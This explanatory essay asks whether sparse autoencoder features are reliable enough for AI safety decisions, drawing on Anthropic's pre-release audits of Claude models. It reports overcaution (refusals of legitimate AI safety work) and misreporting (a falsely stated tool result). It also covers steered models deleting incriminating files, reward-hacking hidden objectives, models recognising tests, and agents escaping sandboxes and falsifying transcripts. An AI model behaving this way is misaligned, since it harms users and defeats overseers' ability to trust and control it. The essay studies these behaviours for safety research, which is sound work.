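# Are Sparse Autoencoder Features Reliable Enough for Safety Decisions?

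## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would a safety decision ask of it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. These parts are called features, and each has a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "bugs in code" or "deception". Features like "deception" interest AI safety researchers because a model's text does not always reveal how the model produced it. The internal activity might show that the model was composing a lie, or had recognised a conversation as a test, when the text gave no sign of it. AI developers have already used features when assessing their models. How far they can rely on features for a safety decision depends partly on what features are and partly on what must be true for that decision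 to be sound.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has about 4,000 entries. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

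A natural first approach is to read the entries one at a time. An entry is called a neuron at the places in the network where the architecture gives individual entries their own role. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried to explain neurons in 2022 and 2023, with limited success. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes one that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. An alarm based on this neuron would be nearly useless, because nobody could tell whether a citation or Korean text had set it off.

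The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is still unproven. It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that used those could represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Some neurons would then have to serve several concepts, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats as a simple pigeonhole argument. Because the directions overlap slightly, concepts interfere with one another, and the presence of one looks like the faint presence of others. If most concepts are absent from most text, overlapping concepts rarely occur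 together and interference does little harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore identifies rare concepts as the natural candidates for superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one network, five properties of the input had to pass through two dimensions. When the properties were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

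Superposition does occur in at least some networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. A network with dimensions to spare could still spread a concept over several neurons, so *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, not as the same thing as polysemanticity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, whose work at Anthropic did most to make SAEs prominent, call the theory useful but not much tested. They also find it plausible that some concepts occupy surfaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, so when a concept does not fit that form, the SAE will still return features, but they may be fragments of the concept.

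### From an activation to a few features

The SAE has its own set of features, many more than the activation x has entries. For example, the SAEs that one group released for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,000 or 128,000 features. The SAE processes x in two steps.

The encoder computes a strength for every feature. For feature i it multiplies the entries of x by a set of learned weights wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

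fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code. Nearly all of it should be zero, and a feature fires when its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the features that fired, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Whatever the rebuilt activation x̂ misses is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a great many activations:

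loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows with each strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could make it tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the reconstruction.

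A feature has a direction and a separate rule for when it fires. A monitor depends on the rule, while an attempt to change behaviour depends on the direction. The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not meaning. Templeton and colleagues say these are a proxy for features that people can interpret, and that they do not know how to tell whether they have struck the right balance between the two.

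A small example shows what the proxy does. Suppose activations have just two entries and the dictionary, the SAE's full set of features, has three directions of length 1: horizontal (1,0), vertical (0,1) and slanted (0.6,0.8). Three units of horizontal and four of vertical rebuild the activation (3,4) exactly. So do five units of slanted, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Reconstruction error is zero both ways, but the sparsity term is 3 + 4 = 7 for horizontal plus vertical and only 5 for slanted. Mixtures lie in between (t units of slanted, topped up with the other two, give 7 − 0.4t), so the exact reconstruction with the smallest sparsity term uses slanted alone.

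If the slanted direction is removed from the dictionary, the same activation is split into horizontal and vertical parts. Suppose people had labelled the vertical feature "deception". It would fire at strength 4 with the two-direction dictionary but not fire at all with the three-direction one, even though the model and the text are the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the general point that a low reconstruction error means the features reproduce the activations, but does not rule out that a quite different dictionary would do so equally well. We also can't check the features against the correct ones, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) points out.

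The charge on strength has a side effect, too. With λ = 1, the slanted feature ends up at 4.5 instead of 5, because trimming it saves more in the sparsity term than it costs in reconstruction. This shrinkage is one reason for the variety of SAE designs now in use:

- A ReLU SAE, the original design, keeps every positive strength and relies on the charge to make most of them vanish.
- A TopK SAE drops the charge and keeps only the K largest strengths for each token.
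- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, K per token on average, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero any strength below a learned threshold and leaves the rest at full size.

The choice affects when a feature fires. In a TopK SAE, for instance, a feature fires only if it is among the k strongest on that token, so a concept could be present at its usual strength without its feature firing.

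### Where labels come from

Training gives each feature a direction and a firing rule, but no description. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a lot of text through the model and look for what the passages that make the feature fire most strongly have in common. Templeton and colleagues used the top 20 passages for each feature. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the models they studied, showed an explainer model 40 short passages per feature with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for a brief description. They put the cost at $200 for a million features.

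A label produced this way is a guess, which automated scoring then tests. A scoring model receives the label and a mixture of passages, some of which made the feature fire. In detection, it picks out those passages. In fuzzing, it sees passages with particular tokens marked and judges whether the right tokens are marked. Simulation, an older method, has the scoring model predict the feature's strength at every token, then correlates the predictions with the real strengths. It costs at least five times as much. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement, but not enough to treat the scores as interchangeable with human ratings.

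How well a label fits a feature depends heavily on which passages are used to write and test it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest passages are specific but fit weaker firings badly. A test that also uses only the strongest passages won't reveal this problem. Labels written from passages across the whole range risk being too broad to be useful. Templeton and colleagues found a similar difference between strong and weak firings when they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong firings matched their labels well, but weak ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly for other San Francisco landmarks.

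These scores also measure whether a label fits its feature, but not whether it fits other features too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) shows, in a set of 722 features labeled by people, that one description can cover many features. Its author expects this to happen more often with machine-written labels, but has not measured it. Newer systems, such as the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), have AI agents propose, test and revise labels in a loop, which should at least filter out the weaker guesses.

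Better labelling leaves another gap, because labelling starts from occasions when the feature fired. It does not measure the feature's sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was harder to measure than whether firings match the label.

### What a "deception" feature shows

In 2023, Anthropic researchers showed that an SAE could find interpretable features in a one-layer language model. The next year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The features it found included ones labeled "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength", "sycophantic praise" and "developing biological weapons".

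The passages that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" feature included a complaint about a company that pulls a bait-and-switch in an acquisition and another about prosecutors who go back on their word once the accused has confessed. The "biding time" feature fired on lines of dialogue about waiting for revenge. These texts are about people scheming, and any large training set contains many like them. A feature that fires on such texts might be active because the model itself is scheming, or because it is processing a thriller, summarising a court case or explaining why it will not deceive anyone.

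Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of safety-relevant features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". When they asked Claude about itself, features related to dangerous AI fired, but they noted that a model might use such a feature simply to say that its training had made it harmless. They concluded that they had found many features that were plausibly useful for safety but had not shown that any were actually useful. Later readers have sometimes paid less attention to these cautions than to the list of features.

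### Intervening, and the alternative of a probe

Firing shows that a feature accompanies a concept. To learn whether it does anything, researchers change it and let the model carry on. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation. Steering adds the feature's direction or strengthens it. One line of arithmetic covers both:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

Here f is the feature's strength on that token, f′ is the strength the researcher wants, and d is the feature's direction. Setting f′ to zero is called ablation, and setting it high is called steering. The formula leaves the reconstruction error in place. An experimenter who instead replaced x with the SAE's reconstruction would also delete everything the SAE had failed to capture, and could easily attribute the resulting change to the feature.

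What an ablation removes depends on the dictionary, as the reading did. In the example above, ablating the slanted feature changes (3,4) to (0,0). If the dictionary has only horizontal and vertical features, ablating the vertical one leaves (3,0).

Steering produced the best-known results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In a more safety-relevant test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude agreed, but this was untrue because a model of this type cannot forget a word still in its input. When they raised an "internal conflict" feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Templeton and colleagues add that interesting results typically required strengths outside the range they had observed. The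 experiments therefore show what strong steering does, but it takes further evidence to conclude that a feature plays the same role without steering.

The main alternative to a feature is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations labeled for the presence or absence of a concept. To train a probe for deception, they must first decide to look for deception, then gather examples with and without it. An SAE requires neither step, and one expensive training run produces millions of candidate features, some of which nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues, for example, say they might not have predicted the "internal conflict" feature. This is a real advantage when researchers don't know which concepts to look for, but it matters less when they know the concept and already have examples.

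### Four uses, and four meanings of "reliable"

The least demanding use of features is to suggest hypotheses. An investigator has a transcript in which a model did something odd, looks at which features fired, and gets an idea to test by other means. If a feature's label is wrong, the investigator wastes some time. For this use, features only have to lead to useful ideas often enough to justify the time spent looking at them.

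A feature used as an alarm in a monitor has to meet different requirements, because people act only when it fires. Suppose the concept occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the feature fires in every such conversation and in 1 per cent of the others. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one. A feature can also miss half the cases, and those errors are harder to notice than false alarms. The feature does not have to help cause the behaviour, as long as the two remain correlated in deployment.

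Developers can also suppress or strengthen a feature to change what the model does. This change must have the intended effect and leave the model's other abilities intact. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of why it works is mistaken, so in one respect control requires less than explanation does. Control still ranks above using a feature as an alarm, because a mistake here alters the system that people use.

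The requirements are strictest when features are used as evidence that a model is safe to release, largely because the claim is usually negative. For example, testers might conclude that a model was not deceiving them because no deception feature fired during the tests. That inference works only if the dictionary contains the relevant feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their SAEs also accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent that the features don't capture. The interpretation of a feature would also have to hold in situations unlike those the SAE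 was trained on. Templeton and colleagues found some encouraging signs of this, notably that features learned from text alone also fired on matching images, but they called these signs very preliminary.

People who call a feature reliable may mean any of four things. They may mean that the same feature turns up when the SAE is retrained from another random start, or that it is a unit of the model's own computation rather than a by-product of how the SAE divides up activations. Or they may mean that it fires when it should, or that it helps cause the output.

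Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. If activations near (3,4) are common, repeated training runs may learn that slanted direction even when the model's later layers read horizontal and vertical separately. The feature would then recur across runs without being a unit the model itself uses. A feature may also fire on every mention of a concept and have no function, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues raise themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues use slightly different categories, separating recovering a structure, describing it, explaining the computation and being useful, and they also stress that success at one does not imply success at another.

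These uses require different properties. A team that keeps using the same trained SAE can base an alarm on a feature that another training run would not find, as long as the feature fires when it should. A feature used as a handle mainly needs to cause the output. Arguing for a model's release because a feature did not fire requires all four properties, since a failure of any one could also explain why it did not fire.

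## How have AI developers used these features in safety assessments?

Anthropic has used SAE features to investigate several of its models before release, and it describes the results in system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. Its researchers have mostly used features to find things to look into, and have then used other methods to confirm or correct their initial interpretations.

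### A test with a known answer

Investigations of real models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what there was to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately giving a model a flaw. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the language model can learn to exploit their biases. To create the flaw, the researchers taught a model about a range of these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

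Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour.

This shows that SAEs can help investigators find an objective that nobody has told them about, but not that investigators need SAEs to do so. The training data contained text about the biases the model exploited, and a team could make a lot of progress by finding and reading that text. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such text.

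### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the problem of recognised tests

In September 2025, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2025) that, as far as it knew, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model.

The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. During training, Sonnet 4.5 remarked increasingly often that these scenarios looked like tests. Models rarely misbehave after saying this, so good behaviour in a honeypot might not carry over to real situations. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test would not solve this if the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

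Anthropic's researchers looked for unspoken recognition by training an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran the same scenarios through an early version and the final one, averaged each feature's strength across tokens, and ranked the features by how much that average increased. Because the SAE was trained on only one version, they checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed about the same on the others. This check is sensible, but an SAE could pass it even if a feature played a different role in the later model.

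A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose most on the main set of honeypots and on a set of research-sabotage scenarios. A "machine-generated text" feature rose most on blackmail scenarios. "Fictional content and entities" and "Rationalism and AI safety" were each among the ten features that rose most on at least one test. For the main honeypots, Anthropic measured features only on the scenario text, not the model's reply, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. Features barely changed on ordinary documents.

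The researchers inferred evaluation awareness from these four features about fakery, fiction and AI safety, although none of the labels mentions a test. They had also replaced the automatic labels of all four with their own. The same top-ten lists include features for JavaScript code, sexual roleplay and the colons in a common data format. The researchers had to decide which features mattered, and they already knew that the model had begun to mention tests. Their interpretation is plausible, but it would have been much harder to reach from the lists alone.

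They also had evidence that did not depend on an SAE. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores of a new model and an older one:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

When α is zero, the amplified model is the same as the new model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the older model, raising α made the amplified model mention tests more often, and often earlier in its reply. In one example, it called a scenario a test of its honesty about its own future, which the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not. This supports the view that Sonnet 4.5 had become more inclined than Sonnet 4 to see scenarios as tests.

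### Suppressing the features

The researchers next asked whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They chose 14 directions in activation space and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten were the directions of SAE features: the four above and six more, with labels such as "fantasy / fiction" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, for example one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

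At every token, they subtracted a fixed amount s of the direction d from the activation x:

x′ = x − s·d

This intervention is less targeted than ablation because it pushes the activation away from the direction on every token, including those where the feature was at zero. The researchers chose s by trial and error, looking for large effects that did not make the model incoherent. They excluded garbled transcripts from the results.

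| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the main honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Most gave misbehaviour rates of zero or between 1 and 5 per cent. With 100 prompts, 1 per cent is a single transcript, so the smaller effects mean little on their own. The research-sabotage rates come from 50 prompts, and one or a few transcripts changed.

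As a control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the others. These reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour, which rules out the explanation that any steering at this strength makes the model misbehave.

Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the main honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on some tests, but not all of it. Steering raised misbehaviour more in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the main honeypots, which suggests that later training had also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

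The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 longer scenarios, in which another AI model played the other parts and judged the result. In one, Claude managed mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo and learned that toxic runoff was reaching nearby villages. Normally it recognised the scenario as a test and declined to go along with it. When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it continued production and called the effects on villagers' health "a manageable trade-off". Suppressing this feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects in the experiment were well outside the range that random features produced.

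The results above come from experiments in which researchers intervened on the model. To test whether the features also matter without intervention, the researchers collected 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, ten for each honeypot. Among replies that did not mention a test, the strength of the four features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Anthropic stressed that the prediction was weak. The features may well contribute to the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation between replies must come from something else.

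### What did the steering remove?

Anthropic describes the intervention as steering the model towards perceiving its situation as real. But suppressing a direction for fake or suspicious content might make a model less suspicious in general, and therefore easier to talk into harmful acts, whether or not it had any view about tests. The misbehaviour fits this explanation, because the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios and did not pursue bad aims of its own.

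Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly suggests that, for this later model, wondering whether it is in a test may be part of how it recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the habit would also protect people in real use. Steering would have removed that safeguard, and the misbehaviour that followed would overstate the danger in deployment.

Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered Sonnet 4.5 did its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggested that the model might have started taking every action available to it, or that steering had somewhat degraded its reasoning. The random features only partly address this worry, because they may have little to do with honeypots, while the researchers chose several of the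 other features for being highly active on them. A stricter control would use features that are just as active on honeypots but unrelated to fakery, such as the one for colons in data files.

Alternatively, the steering may have done too little. When Anthropic's researchers steered Opus 4.6 in blackmail scenarios, it almost stopped mentioning tests. Yet using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, they still found signs that it recognised the tests in a fairly high share of transcripts. Their criterion was generous, since they counted a transcript if just one description among 50 sampled tokens was suggestive. Still, a model that no longer mentions tests may continue to recognise them. If the same happened with Sonnet 4.5, the rate of 8–9 per cent could be lower than it would be if the model fully believed a scenario.

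The main honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used to train Sonnet 4.5. The model could have learned to behave well in situations that look like honeypots, in which case its perfect score would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This would also explain why suppressing a "fake" direction weakened its good behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, Anthropic stopped training on prompts of this kind. Steering again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. That result would be expected if the training scenarios had created the link between suspecting a test and behaving well, although the two models also differ in other ways.

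Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of safeguards in its safety policy. It based that decision on automated tests of the model's abilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, not on the features. In the alignment assessment, the feature work gave a reason to trust good honeypot scores less, and Anthropic called for more realistic tests. Anthropic also reported no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but warned that the experiments were "far from airtight" and that this absence did not conclusively rule deception out.

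### Claude Opus 4.6: searching the training record

In February 2026, Anthropic also used features to search Claude Opus 4.6's training record for problems. Its researchers listed concepts in advance, including evaluation awareness, deception and distress. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, and the researchers used these pairs to find the matching SAE features. They then tracked those features on a fraction of the post-training transcripts. A Claude-based system searched the flagged transcripts for notable or worrying cases.

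A feature used this way works as an alarm, and some errors are tolerable. A false alarm wastes some computation and perhaps a few minutes of someone's time. A missed case is more serious, but the developer has other chances to catch the problem.

Anthropic judged that one class of evaluation-awareness features fired for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Some of these transcripts came from exercises meant to teach the model not to flatter users during long, emotional conversations. In others, the task was broken. The model wondered whether it was being tested when a database it had to use turned out to be empty, and when it had to prove a theorem it believed was false.

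These findings can help a developer identify training exercises that look artificial or need repair. But the suspicion usually appeared in the model's text, so a text search could have found many of the same transcripts. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also counts only genuine firings, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the features raised or how many cases they missed.

In one case, Opus 4.6 used a tool that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and it falsely reported that the tool had returned 491. When investigators first looked at the transcript, they found features related to bugs and deception, so they considered whether the model meant to deceive.

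The researchers then used features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to compute an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's output. The graph suggested a more innocent cause, that the model had worked out the answer 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and then reported this answer instead of the tool's. Deception features did fire, but on tokens after the wrong report. The activation oracle also described those tokens in terms of deception. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?".

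Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive anyone but then recognised that its statement was misleading. The deception features were therefore informative, but they did not explain why the model made the false statement. Investigators who looked only at those features could easily have reported a deliberate lie.

Timing also mattered when the researchers looked at refusals. Opus 4.6 refused 14 per cent of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, down from around 60 per cent for earlier models. In one case, it refused to write code for a user at Anthropic that would make test prompts look more realistic, partly on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing. That makes little sense, because the code was meant to improve the tests, and the researchers wondered whether the model's stated reason was the real one.

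Features for harmful requests and deception fired on the user's message, before the model began its reply. This suggests that the model really considered the request harmful. The researchers found no features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave its odd justification, and they took this as evidence against a cover story. This second observation is weaker evidence than the first because it assumes that the SAE has a feature for false excuses and that the feature would have fired on one.

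Developers also used features to investigate episodes in which the model, in apparent distress, alternated between two answers to a mathematics problem. In one, it repeatedly calculated that an area was 24 and then wrote 48. The training data had the wrong answer, so training had rewarded the model for saying 48. An attribution graph traced the reply to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which helps explain the mistake. An SAE feature for panic and anxiety also fired in these episodes, but it is much harder to interpret than the "say 48" feature because it also fired in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress.

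Finally, Anthropic repeated the comparison of features across training that had raised concerns about Sonnet 4.5. This time it found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests of misbehaviour, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, both of which a developer would want.

Anthropic dropped SAE features from its steering experiments on Opus 4.6 and used only directions derived from contrasting prompts. Researchers can build such a direction for a concept they have already chosen. Steering with one of these directions moderately increased misbehaviour in the automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Misbehaviour stayed close to zero on three sets of scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, blackmail and similar acts.

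Anthropic released Opus 4.6, again under AI Safety Level 3. The hardest question was whether the model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic relied largely on its staff's impressions to answer it. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully do so. Anthropic judged that none of the alignment problems it had found were serious enough to affect the deployment assessment. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming, gave no formal assessment. The model's outputs mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

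### Other developers, and Anthropic's change of direction

The Sonnet 4.5 audit had some influence outside Anthropic. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named it among the case studies that had shaped his thinking about how to have an impact. By then, his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving particular safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains this change. OpenAI researchers have used SAE features to study how narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly, but they did so in a research project, not a pre-release assessment.

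Investigators of OpenAI's most serious public incident so far seem not to have examined model internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated on site using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so evidence from inside the model would have been valuable. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

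Incidents have also affected Anthropic's judgements. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has kept working on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But it has also developed methods that describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that one of these, the natural language autoencoder, helped reveal unspoken evaluation awareness in the audit of Opus 4.6.

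On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and SAEs were central to this effort. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better.

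This work is urgent partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitoring only its text will miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on its tools for turning activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

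## Do two training runs find the same features?

Anthropic's concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5 rested partly on a few features from one SAE, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Training that SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, would have produced a different dictionary of features. If that dictionary had lacked this feature, the researchers would have seen a different list and might have investigated a different suspicion. The more such a list depends on the seed rather than the language model, the less anyone should trust it.

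### Pairing up features

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. Researchers have to pair features up before they can count how many recur. They usually compare the features' decoder directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers commonly treat two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. In 512 dimensions, their average cosine is about 0.035, ignoring the sign.

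Nearest matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. If one run learned two near-copies of a feature and the other run learned it once, nearest matching counts both copies as recurring, while one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with something else. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods on the same SAEs and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

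### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights, which help determine when a feature fires. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 per cent.

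When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of a run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, yet its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10. Features found in more runs had better labels on average, but a good label does not guarantee that a feature will recur.

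Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept 64 per token, and all of them saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one run, the researchers calculated its stability:

stability = (number of other runs containing a match) / 95

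They called a feature stable if this was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The average was about 75 per cent.

The gap between 30 and 75 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test and a dictionary eight times larger. Features from larger dictionaries match less often between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found this, with matches falling from 92 per cent at 512 features to 55 per cent at 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 features to sort the steps of a model's reasoning into types, and 93 per cent of the features matched across five seeds. This is a rare case of researchers retraining the SAE whose features they wanted to use. Others would have to do the same, because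 one SAE's match rate is little guide to another's.

### What the model loses without them

The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly about spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the features. Among the better labels, "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of those for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Typical unstable features fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", and typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or expressions of uncertainty.

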